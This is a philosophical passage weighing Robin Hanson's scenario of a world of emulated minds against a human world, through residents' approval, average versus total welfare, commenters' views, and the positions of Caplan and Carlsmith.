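Hanson asks readers to try hard to see the em world as its residents would before disowning it. This is reasonable, since farming might have appalled foragers just as much. But the residents' approval is weak evidence that their world is good, because competition also determines who lives in it. If employers copy only people who love work and don't mind deletion, nearly every em will think life is good, however little else it contains. Expansionists would approve of a universe full of factories for the same reason. Readers couldn't do what Hanson asks for a world without consciousness, because nothing in it would have a point of view.

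Comparing the two worlds by welfare gives an answer that doesn't depend on what their residents admire, but it does depend on whether we use average or total welfare. Suppose 10 billion people each have a welfare of 10, on a scale where a life below zero is not worth living, and a trillion ems each have a welfare of 1. The human world has ten times the average welfare, but the em world has ten times the total. If each em instead had a welfare of −0.1, the em world's total would be as far below zero as the human world's is above it. Hanson's claim that poor minds would be happy therefore matters a great deal, because in such a crowded world even a small difference in each em's welfare can make the total positive or negative.

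Commenters in a thread on Overcoming Bias divide along similar lines. One says that poor people today have good lives on the whole, so it would not be better if they had never existed. Another would prefer a world with far fewer people who lived much better. A third objects that poverty now means hunger, disease and dead infants for many people. Most readers will think of these first when they imagine a poor future.

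Caplan judges the future by what happens to biological humans, whom he regards as his real descendants. By that standard, Hanson's scenario could be wonderful. Humans could no longer earn wages, but they would live comfortably on their investments, and their total wealth would soar even as their share of all wealth fell. The danger is that ems might seize human property. About a hundred generations of ems could pass in one human year, so if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of it happening within a year would be around 40 per cent. Caplan is less worried about falling behind in numbers. In Bet On It's *Good News About Subsistence*, he points out that a family with few children need not die out, as long as it replaces itself. That may satisfy people who mainly want their way of life to continue, but not Bostrom, who also objects to a shrinking share.

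Carlsmith doesn't want to make today's values the permanent standard, because he thinks they are incoherent and expects people to learn better ones. But he doesn't have to approve of whatever values competition selects. If a good argument persuaded ems that deletion was harmless, it might persuade us too. But if they believed it only because employers had stopped copying everyone who disagreed, their belief would give us no reason to change our minds.
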